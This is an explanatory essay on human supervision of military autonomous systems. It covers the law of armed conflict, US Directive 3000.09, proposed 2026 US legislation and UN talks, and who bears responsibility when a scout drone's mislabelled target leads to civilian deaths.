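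How an evacuation robot operates can determine who lives, even though it uses no force. Suppose it has room for only one of two wounded soldiers, and they must climb in themselves. Even without software for choosing patients, it will favour the soldier who can still climb, who is probably less badly hurt. Someone has to make that choice deliberately. The soldiers in the Dutch trial considered human judgement critical for deciding whom to treat first, and a medic watching by video could choose the patient while the robot handles the driving.

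If the medic cannot be reached, waiting is also dangerous. Suppose the more seriously wounded soldier needs surgery within an hour and the drive takes 50 minutes. The robot can wait up to 10 minutes for an answer. After that, the safest default is to go, as it was for the evacuation vehicle that met a fallen tree. The robot should take the person selected by a rule that medics set beforehand.

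## What do law and military policy require of the supervisor?

An air force can decide whether a pilot must approve a scout drone's route. It has less freedom over attacks, because the law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan or decide them. States agreed on these duties long before drones could choose targets, and the duties apply equally to a rifle, an artillery battery and a jet flown by software. Military policies add rules that are stricter than the law on some points and vaguer on others.

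### Duties in an attack

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined. The United States never ratified it but accepts its core rules on attacks as binding. Suppose the pilot in the earlier example is about to attack the missile launcher, and three buses are 200 metres away from it.

Under the rule of distinction, the pilot may aim only at fighters and military objectives, such as the launcher. If the pilot is unsure whether someone beside it is a civilian, the protocol requires the pilot to treat that person as one. The rule of proportionality forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. No formula exists for making this comparison. Software can estimate how many passengers a blast would kill, but the military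 advantage depends on facts the drone may not have, such as whether the launcher is about to fire on a city or has run out of missiles.

People who plan or decide on an attack must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. The pilot might use a smaller missile or wait ten minutes for the buses to leave. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If a fourth bus stops beside the launcher while the missile is in the air, the pilot may have to divert the missile.

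Many states take "feasible" to mean whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the duty to verify requires less when time is short. A pilot with several minutes should look at the launcher through another camera if there is one, but two seconds is too short for that. The duty also binds planners, so a force does not escape it by rushing its own pilots. Planners who gave one pilot eight armed drones, knowing that nobody could check eight sets of targets, could feasibly have sent fewer.

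The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so a scout that takes pictures is not attacking, and a jammer usually isn't either. But anyone who orders an attack based on the scout's pictures must still do what is feasible to verify the target. The protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and a commander who blocks a town's ambulance radios without considering the consequences has probably breached that duty. For evacuation, the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who gets treatment first. A robot that takes whichever wounded soldier can climb aboard would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

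### Why no treaty rule names a supervisor

None of these rules mentions a human supervisor. The negotiators of 1977 wrote about "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and could assume that these would be people. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines came closer to the problem by forbidding unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Its drafters accepted that nobody would be watching the mines and limited how long they could stay dangerous, but no treaty sets a similar limit for drones.

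States disagree about how much human supervision the law requires. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* states that the law imposes duties on persons, not weapons, and does not require a weapon to make legal determinations. On this view, a commander can comply by making a sound judgement before launch, and the law does not always require anyone to monitor the attack after that. Other states and the International Committee of the Red Cross also hold that the duties fall on people, but they conclude that because people must weigh civilian harm and cancel unlawful attacks, they need enough control over the weapon to do both.

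The disagreement is clearest over the duty to cancel an attack. This duty arises when a problem "becomes apparent", but nothing can become apparent to a commander who has no radio link to the drone. On a narrow reading, the commander has broken no rule, just as gunners break none when a bus drives into the path of a shell they have already fired. That comparison is fair for a weapon that lands in 30 seconds but much weaker for a drone that searches for two hours, because the commander knows that civilians will probably move in that time.

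The duty to choose suitable weapons may settle some of these cases without a new treaty. If civilians live nearby and a force sends a drone that nobody can stop when it also has one with a working link, it would struggle to show that it took every feasible precaution. This argument fails where the enemy jams every link. The commander must then either accept limits strict enough to make the attack lawful without supervision, or not attack.

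### Directive 3000.09

American policy is more detailed. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually, so a human need not approve every shot.

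The Directive divides weapons into categories according to who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means that the operator is on the loop as a supervisor and can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

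Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request further instructions. Before fielding, they look for test results, adequate training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

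The Directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones from fast or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. A weapon that protects a crewed platform qualifies for this exemption only if it is on board that platform. The Directive also exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers. It does not apply to unarmed platforms.

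The table applies these categories to drones flying with a fighter.

| What the drone does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a launcher the pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attacks any hostile aircraft it finds in a set area for ten minutes | Probably autonomous | Probably |
| Shoots down a missile heading for the drone itself, unless the pilot stops it | Operator-supervised | No |
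| Shoots down a missile heading for the fighter, unless the pilot stops it | Operator-supervised | Probably |
| Jams a radar by itself | Autonomous, but non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
| Searches for launchers, unarmed | Outside the Directive | No |

The order to attack any hostile aircraft in an area is hard to classify because an operator may select a "specific target group", and a pilot might argue that "hostile aircraft in this box" is such a group. It makes more sense to require that the operator know of the actual aircraft, because if pilots could select targets just by describing them, almost any order would turn an autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one. Which reading applies determines whether senior officials ever examine the drone. The same ambiguity affects the "pilot-defined parameters" within which the YFQ-44A can fire. The Air Force's assurance that only a human will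 decide to release a weapon is stricter than the Directive, but the service could change it.

Oddly, the drone may defend itself against a missile without the senior review, but it probably needs the review to defend the pilot, because its interceptor is not on board the fighter. The Air Force could argue that the review is unnecessary in both cases because a missile aimed at the formation also threatens the drones. The drafters were probably thinking of ships' guns and base defences rather than drones that protect the aircraft leading them.

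More importantly, the Directive does not apply to the scout, although a wrong label from it can lead the pilot to attack the wrong target. The pilot still has to use the missile with appropriate care and obey the law of war. But the officials who review weapons don't have to check how often the scout mistakes lorries for launchers, or whether its pictures are good enough for the pilot to notice the mistake.

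The 2023 version was still in force in July 2026, when Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) and Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) described it as existing policy. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the disputed definitions.

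### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put the Directive's review process into law and to specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase had lacked a clear definition. Under the committee's text, operators would have to be able to supervise these systems, intervene in their operation and stop them. The systems would need fail-safes that allow manual control, give the people in charge enough data to monitor them, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. They would also have to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

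The monitoring requirement would help the pilot who has one icon and two seconds, if "adequate" data means the evidence behind the icon. The requirement for a means of intervention would help less because the rules, as the Arms Control Association describes them, set no minimum time for the supervisor to intervene. In the airliner example, the drone had a working stop button, but the supervisor's order came too late.

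Fail-safes have a similar limit, because a pilot cannot take manual control of a drone over a jammed link. A drone with no antenna, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, could not return to manual control at all.

After an accident, a drone's log could help investigators find a weakness quickly and warn other crews, for example if it showed that the software had labelled an aircraft hostile mainly because the aircraft had not answered an electronic challenge. But a record of the software's logic would not show what the supervisor saw, or for how long. Investigators would also need that information to judge whether the supervisor had actually made a decision or had simply approved the software's.

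The committee also proposed a central collection of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may be its most valuable idea. When a supervisor stops a wrong attack, nobody is hurt, and the incident may leave no trace outside the unit. With enough records of near misses, the Pentagon could start to estimate how many of the machines' mistakes supervisors catch. However, the office that would oversee the testing of these systems may have trouble doing that job. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

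Much of the committee's language follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Its sponsors want the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping "continuous and rigorous human oversight". These aims conflict whenever oversight limits how many machines a force can use.

The Coons–Reed bill oddly defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" by how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed. Level 1 means that failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and level 2 means that the risk would be moderate or high. The bill does not assign a particular amount of supervision to either level, so an engineer who learned that a drone was at level 2 would not know whether a pilot had to approve its shots.

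The bill is clearer about what designers must provide. Operators must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. Before fielding a system, the Pentagon must have a way to notice changes in its data or surroundings that could make it fail. An approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", which could be a weakness if new software makes an identical-looking drone behave differently. The bill calls for more tests when a system's behaviour changes, but lets the Pentagon's testing director decide how extensive some of them should be.

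One exception in the bill would allow a weapon that no one monitors continuously. The secretary of defense would first have to find it safer and more reliable for its purpose than approved alternatives that humans supervise continuously. The secretary would then notify Congress's defence committees, any of which could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. Comparing the weapon with supervised alternatives is a reasonable test in principle, but air forces have barely begun the trials it would depend on.

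The Coons–Reed bill also exempts unarmed platforms, so its rules would not apply to the scout itself. They might still apply to the software that labels the scout's pictures, because the bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities". The jammer raises a similar problem in another bill from which the committee took substantial portions, U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Kelly's bill would have commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, but it defines force as kinetic, so this requirement would not cover jamming that cuts off a hospital.

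Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's text essentially bans autonomous lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The text forbids such force only when human judgment falls below the appropriate level, which the Pentagon would still largely define.

### Stricter bills, and what became of the committee's text

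Two other bills would come closer to covering the scout. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets, as well as to those that attack them. A scout that proposes targets does this, though lawyers could dispute whether an unarmed drone is part of a weapon system.

In July, three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios reported that it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI for the first five years. A pilot could not rely on the scout's label, even if a second program agreed with it, but might satisfy the rule by looking at the vehicle through another camera. This would reduce the risk of the same mistake occurring in both checks. It would also slow attacks, though the bill exempts missile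 defence.

The same bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal force, so a military could choose the least demanding of the three. A supervisor who watches several drones and can stop any of them provides oversight, even if they rarely have time to do so. The rule on verifying targets may therefore protect more people than the rule on human involvement.

None of these proposals had become law by the end of the summer. The committee approved its text by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June 2026, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. The reported bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has one section on autonomous weapons policy and another on human oversight of the use of force. A third calls for an assessment of how AI affects soldiers' skills, which Patriot's history suggests is worth having. The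 Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that a motion to move toward debating the bill failed in the full Senate on 14 July. The House had already voted down the terms for debating its own version. BillTrack50 (2026) records that the Senate motion was withdrawn on 23 July.

In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards into the bill. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. It includes autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. But this text is only ready for introduction and is not law, and the Senate's supervision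 rules should count only as a committee-approved proposal.

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which could affect who supervises drones and how well they know the job. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and that the services were to receive directions on robotics careers. Keeping specialists in the job could avoid the rapid turnover that Hawley criticised in Patriot units. Common training would also help when operators from different services hand over a drone in flight. However, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply, with no mention of supervision.

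### Britain, Austria and the UN talks

British policy is similarly flexible. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it through limits set beforehand. The ministry warned that real-time supervision could sometimes be an unnecessary constraint, for example when a ship is under attack by hypersonic missiles and its defences may have to fire faster than a person can react.

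Under this policy, a British pilot could give a drone a target type, an area and a time limit, and then leave it alone. The context would determine whether that was enough involvement. It might be enough over open sea in wartime, but would be much harder to justify on an airliner route.

Austria has led the diplomatic campaign for a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. Its position is closer to Britain's in practice than the wording suggests, because states that want a treaty generally also accept advance limits on targets, area and duration as part of control. The main difference is that Britain's approach lets it decide for itself what the context requires, subject to existing law, while a treaty would let other states object that a particular weapon breaks a shared rule.

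Governments have debated human control of autonomous weapons for more than a decade at United Nations meetings in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed a principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. They also agreed that interaction between people and machines can take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. States could accept this whether or not they wanted a supervisor at the moment of firing.

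Recent drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This includes both "judgement", the word American officials prefer, and "control", the word Austria and many others want. "Context-appropriate" lets each side keep its own view of how much is enough. The drafts make the phrase more specific by attaching practical measures, including limits on targets, duration and area.

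The negotiators' mandate ran until the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Adopting the phrase there would not by itself create a binding rule, because a new protocol binds only the states that join it. The UN General Assembly can act by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations on autonomous weapons, but such resolutions do not bind states either.

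### Should the wording stay flexible?

Defenders of phrases such as "appropriate levels" argue that no single level of supervision suits every weapon. A rule that a person must approve each shot would protect the passengers on the buses near the launcher, but it could lead to the loss of a ship whose crew had 10 seconds to stop a missile. It would also outlaw automatic defences that navies have used for decades. A rule that a person must only be able to veto a shot would allow the ship's gun but give the bus passengers too little protection. Lawmakers could write a separate rule for each case, but engineers would soon build weapons that the rules didn't cover.

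Flexible wording also makes agreement possible, because states that would never promise to keep a human in the loop may accept "judgement and control". Others can then ask whether they provide it, but the benefit is small if those states never have to answer.

The main objection is that the armed force that wants to use a weapon usually decides how much human judgement is appropriate. Requiring less lets it act faster, while civilians suffer most of the harm from a mistake. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether a colonel's judgement was "appropriate" than whether a weapon has a stop button, especially when the tests, the rules of engagement and the video are all secret. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) analysed the Senate proposals in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* and found that important gaps in the protection of civilians remain.

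Flexible wording can also hide a gradual loss of human control. A force might begin with pilots who approve every launch, then let them approve groups of targets, and finally have them set only an area and a time limit. It could call each arrangement appropriate to its context, and no single change would clearly break the rule, even though the pilots would no longer choose individual targets.

Lawmakers could leave the amount of supervision open and still require a force to justify the amount it chose. For each type of mission, the force would have to record who judges the target, what they can see, how much time they need and have, and what share of planted mistakes they catch in simulation. It would have to make a new record whenever the software or the number of drones per pilot changed. The ship's gun could meet this requirement with no one approving its shots, because people had decided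 beforehand what it may fire at. Supervision by the pilot with one icon and two seconds would not meet it, unless the record showed that someone else had already made the decision. Reviewers with security clearance could check the record without publishing it and without first agreeing on what "appropriate" means.

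## Who is responsible when a machine in a support role contributes to harm?

A record of who judged a target matters most after an attack kills the wrong people. Suppose an unarmed scout drone flies ahead of a fighter over a valley where the enemy hides rocket launchers. Its software labels a lorry as a launcher about to fire. The pilot has six seconds, sees the label but no picture, and fires. The lorry is carrying steel pipes to a building site, and the missile kills the driver and two passengers.

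The label came from a software update that the pilot's commander had accepted two days earlier. The old version missed 10 in 100 launchers, and the new one misses 3. But the new version mislabels 5 in 100 lorries with long loads, up from 1 in 100. The developer's engineers noted this in a technical annex. The military tester had three days and only 20 such lorries in the test images, and the test showed no errors. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, a test that small has about a 36 per cent chance of showing none. The commander read a one-page summary that reported more launchers found and no new problems.

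| | Knew | Could control | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The label, but not that the software had changed | Whether to fire | Any check possible in six seconds, and restraint if the label was not enough |
| Commander | That the software was new and the test short | Whether to accept the update, and what pilots had to see before firing | Questions about what the test had left out, and a warning to pilots |
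| Tester | That the test included few lorries with long loads | How to test and what to report | A clear statement of how little the result proved |
| Developer | The higher error rate | The training, the release and the warning | A warning that would reach the commander |
| State | That its testers and pilots were short of time | Budgets, test rules and the pilot's workload | Enough time for both, and an honest investigation |

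The engineers knew about the weakness but could not stop the missile, and the pilot, who could have held fire, did not know the weakness existed.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the common view that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely. On this view, it is clear who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. For example, people who burn down their house with a candle are to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

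Matthias argues that machines that keep learning after delivery do not fit this scheme. He imagines a Mars rover that remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross, relies on those memories, and drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Since neither could have predicted the accident, it would be unfair to blame either of them.

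*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that this could happen, or if the machine learned to make choices that they could not predict. A commander is responsible for an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place, but the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for what it hits. The aircraft cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.

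Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers. A child can decide whom to shoot, so the adult who gave the order does not fully control the result. But the child does not understand enough to be held responsible for it. Sparrow thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone takes responsibility for killing them, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

The argument is weaker for the scout, whose software did not learn over the valley. People trained it, measured its errors and chose to install it. Both philosophers also allow for blame in a case like this. Matthias notes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning buyers of its dangers, and Sparrow excuses only manufacturers who have made the system's limits clear. A sentence in a technical annex hardly makes those limits clear, especially if the developer also wrote the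 optimistic summary.

### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander does have control. He holds that commanders control an outcome if it would reliably happen when they gave an order and would not happen otherwise. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to attack legitimate targets in a region controls whether people there risk being bombed, but not whether the drone bombs one particular group, since in slightly different conditions it might have bombed another group or none. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. Nobody would excuse the killer for not controlling which captive dies.

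Suppose 40 lorries with long loads cross the valley each day. On average, the old software would mislabel two of them every five days, and the new software mislabels two every day. The commander chose the update that made such mistakes five times as common, though not the lorry with the pipes.

Himmelreich's commander is answerable but not necessarily blameworthy. Himmelreich describes the head of a mountain rescue service who knowingly sends rangers into danger to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The head must explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if it was negligent or reckless. The commander in the valley also had a reason to take the risk, because the old software missed more launchers, which also kill people. Filler (2026) argues more generally in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably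 reduce harm may also be doing wrong.

Himmelreich adds that mistakes are foreseeable, because everyone knows no weapon is perfect and armed forces tell commanders how often theirs fail. But if a commander only has to foresee that something might go wrong, this standard can't distinguish careful commanders from careless ones. This commander knew the scout could be wrong but believed the update had not made it worse. If the commander deserves blame, it is for not asking how many lorries the tester had tried, since the answer would have exposed the problem.

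Other writers divide responsibility among several people instead of looking for one who controlled everything. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Under this approach, the developer in the valley case would answer for the buried warning, the tester for the overconfident report, and the commander for the question nobody asked.

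Dividing responsibility fits the case better than blaming one person, but it may result in very little accountability overall. If each of the five parties made a small and understandable omission, three deaths could lead to only five mild reprimands. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this happens even without AI. The commander trusts the intelligence, the staff who prepared it feel pressured by the commander, and all of them can believe that the fault lies elsewhere.

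### Does the gap close when a person fires?

A person pulled the trigger in the valley, but responsibility may still be unclear. In 2007, Sparrow described fighter pilots whose computers turn radar data into icons marked friend or foe, and asked whether a pilot who trusts a wrong icon is responsible for the deaths that follow.

Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would be. The machine scout produced the label, though it did not fire the missile. If a human scout had carelessly reported the lorry as a "launcher", that scout would be responsible for the report, and the pilot who trusted it would have a good excuse. When software makes the report, the pilot has the same excuse, but there is no human scout to hold responsible.

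The responsibility gap has therefore moved from the decision to fire to the machine's labelling of the target. It is harder to see there because the official report will name the pilot as the person who decided. The gap shrinks only if other people take over the human scout's duty of care. The developer, the tester and the commander could share it. The pilot could also take it over if given a clear picture and a minute to study it, but not if given only a one-word label and six seconds to decide.

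Bo gives a real example of how little a human decision can add. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo is replying, thinks people worry too much about the responsibility gap. Human soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake, and nobody goes to prison for it. In Heller's view, a gap caused by machines matters only if it is larger than the existing one. Bo answers that nobody has the statistics on human error needed to compare the two, and that armies should not accept the existing gap either.

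Heller is right about some cases. If the developer, tester and commander had all done careful work and the scout had still mislabelled the lorry, the deaths would have been an accident of the kind careful human scouts also cause. But here several people could easily have prevented the mistake, and the last person's honest mistake should not excuse the others.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

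One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the focus on those mistakes hid the faults of the designers, managers and regulators.

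The pilot could easily end up in the same position. The cockpit recording shows the pilot firing, while the annex is in a company's files. An inquiry could quickly establish who fired, but to cover the other four rows of the table it would also have to ask why the label was wrong. Still, if the rules required pilots to see a target before firing, the pilot broke them and would deserve some of the blame.

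Elish's idea is less reliable as a prediction of what armed forces do, because they often blame nobody. After a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado in 2003, American investigators found that the crew had followed procedures. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after people who had watched an aid worker's car for hours mistook him for a bomber. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished no one.

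The air force can therefore treat the attack on the lorry as pilot error or an honest mistake without having to examine the update. According to an Adam Mickiewicz University summary of a paper on autonomous weapons, philosophers have paid too little attention to how armed forces assign responsibility in practice and to the incentives of the commanders who assign it.

### How people divide the blame

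Experiments can show whom people are likely to blame, though not who deserves blame. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz asked people about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. A human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to launch it. More than 80 per cent of those willing to judge the machines morally said that the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. But they blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and mostly made no such distinction for the machines. The researchers attribute this to people seeing the pilot as part of a chain of command that had approved the strike, and so as having a justification for launching it.

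By that reasoning, the public might be lenient with the pilot over the valley, who acted as expected. However, the experiment did not include a human who acts on a machine's bad advice. The risk to the victim was also known in the experiment, while the pilot did not know that civilians were there.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) presented Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers to people in the United States, Germany and Japan. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans. This is a problem for the lorry driver's relatives, because blaming the scout does not make anyone improve the next test.

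People's sense of their own responsibility also depends on how the system is designed. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. Software left them with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, and in the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. Those with one option felt less responsible for the crash, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change, so participants who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the developer.

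The overseers could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, and rejecting would not have saved the drone. The pilot had a more useful alternative, because holding fire would have saved the people in the lorry, so the pilot will probably feel responsible, perhaps too much so. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2026 review of how such teams fail, cites research in which operators took more than their share of the blame for failures but shared the credit for successes across the team.

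Some military ethicists fear that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The delivery-drone experiment supports this only where the machine leaves people no real choice, and its participants were civilians who knew that nobody could get hurt.

### Where each legal route fails

The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. The pilot meant to hit a launcher and struck civilians by mistake, so the pilot did not commit this crime. The developer, tester and commander did not intend to attack civilians either, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that an engineer's work months earlier had caused this attack. Bo wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with autonomous weapons or AI targeting software.

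Bo expects the law to put more weight on risks that people knowingly took and on failures to supervise. A commander who had read the annex and accepted the update anyway might then be guilty. But if only knowledge counts, commanders can avoid liability by not reading annexes, so the law would also have to cover what they should have known. Military law can already punish carelessness through offences such as dereliction of duty, although the force that accepted the software would normally decide whether to bring the charge.

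Under command responsibility, superiors are guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. This does not apply here because no subordinate committed a crime. The scout is equipment, which cannot commit one, and the pilot made an honest mistake.

State responsibility avoids the problem of proving intent. The pilot, the commander and the military tester all belong to the armed forces, so international law treats their conduct as the state's. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies this to the decision to authorise a system, even if the attack comes much later and the commander did not know exactly what the system would do. Relatives would still have to show that the state had broken a rule. The best rule to rely on is the duty to verify targets,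 because it also binds the planners, who could have required a second sensor.

Even with a good case, the relatives would have trouble finding a court to hear it. International claims normally go from one government to another, and a government that is losing a war may not make this claim a priority. Courts in the relatives' own country usually cannot hear claims against a foreign state for what its forces did in combat.

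Product liability looks more promising, because a plaintiff does not need to prove that the maker intended harm, and the annex shows that the developer knew of the weakness. But American law protects military suppliers through the government contractor defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch could not open against the water because it opened outward. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

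The scout's developer might not meet these conditions. The government approved an update that would find more launchers, but it may never have specified how the software should tell launchers from pipes. The developer would also have to persuade a court that the annex counted as a warning.

A court might dismiss a victim's lawsuit without deciding who was responsible. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because the deaths had resulted from combat. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that someone wrongly targeted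 by a system has no real legal recourse.

### If the lorry carried friendly soldiers

Suppose the three people in the lorry had been soldiers from the pilot's own army. The rules against attacking civilians would not apply. If the soldiers were American, their families also could not sue the US government, because the Feres doctrine, named after a 1950 Supreme Court case, bars claims for injuries that arise from military service. The families could try to sue the developer, as Boyle's father did, but the developer could use the contractor defence and might also argue that the deaths resulted from combat.

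The soldiers' families would at least receive military death benefits without having to prove fault, and they would be more likely to get an investigation. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers training in Afghanistan and killed four. The pilot first faced manslaughter charges and finally received a reprimand and a fine of about $5,700 for dereliction of duty. This was not a clear case of Elish's crumple zone, because the pilot dropped the bomb after a controller had said to hold fire. But Canada held its own inquiry, as Britain did after the Tornado. The driver of the pipe lorry may have no government able to insist on one, although the scout made the same mistake in both cases.

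### Names, logs, reports and payments

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which covers robot swarms in disaster relief, suggests a table that links a swarm's actions to particular engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. For the scout, the training, test, acceptance and cockpit display could each have a named person responsible, who would sign a statement of what they had checked. This would do most good before the accident, because a tester who has to sign for the result is more likely to write down that it is based on 20 lorries.

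Naming a responsible person without giving them authority only creates another crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The tester had three days to test the update, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the result unless they could refuse the update or demand another week.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens go further and propose "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing would agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, even if that person could not otherwise be blamed. This resembles the commander's signature on an advance control directive, but it also covers actions nobody foresaw. A general who might have to resign over a pipe lorry would have a good reason to pay for longer tests. Imprisoning that general for something nobody could have foreseen would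 be wrong, so the promise should cover apologies, resignation and compensation, but not criminal punishment.

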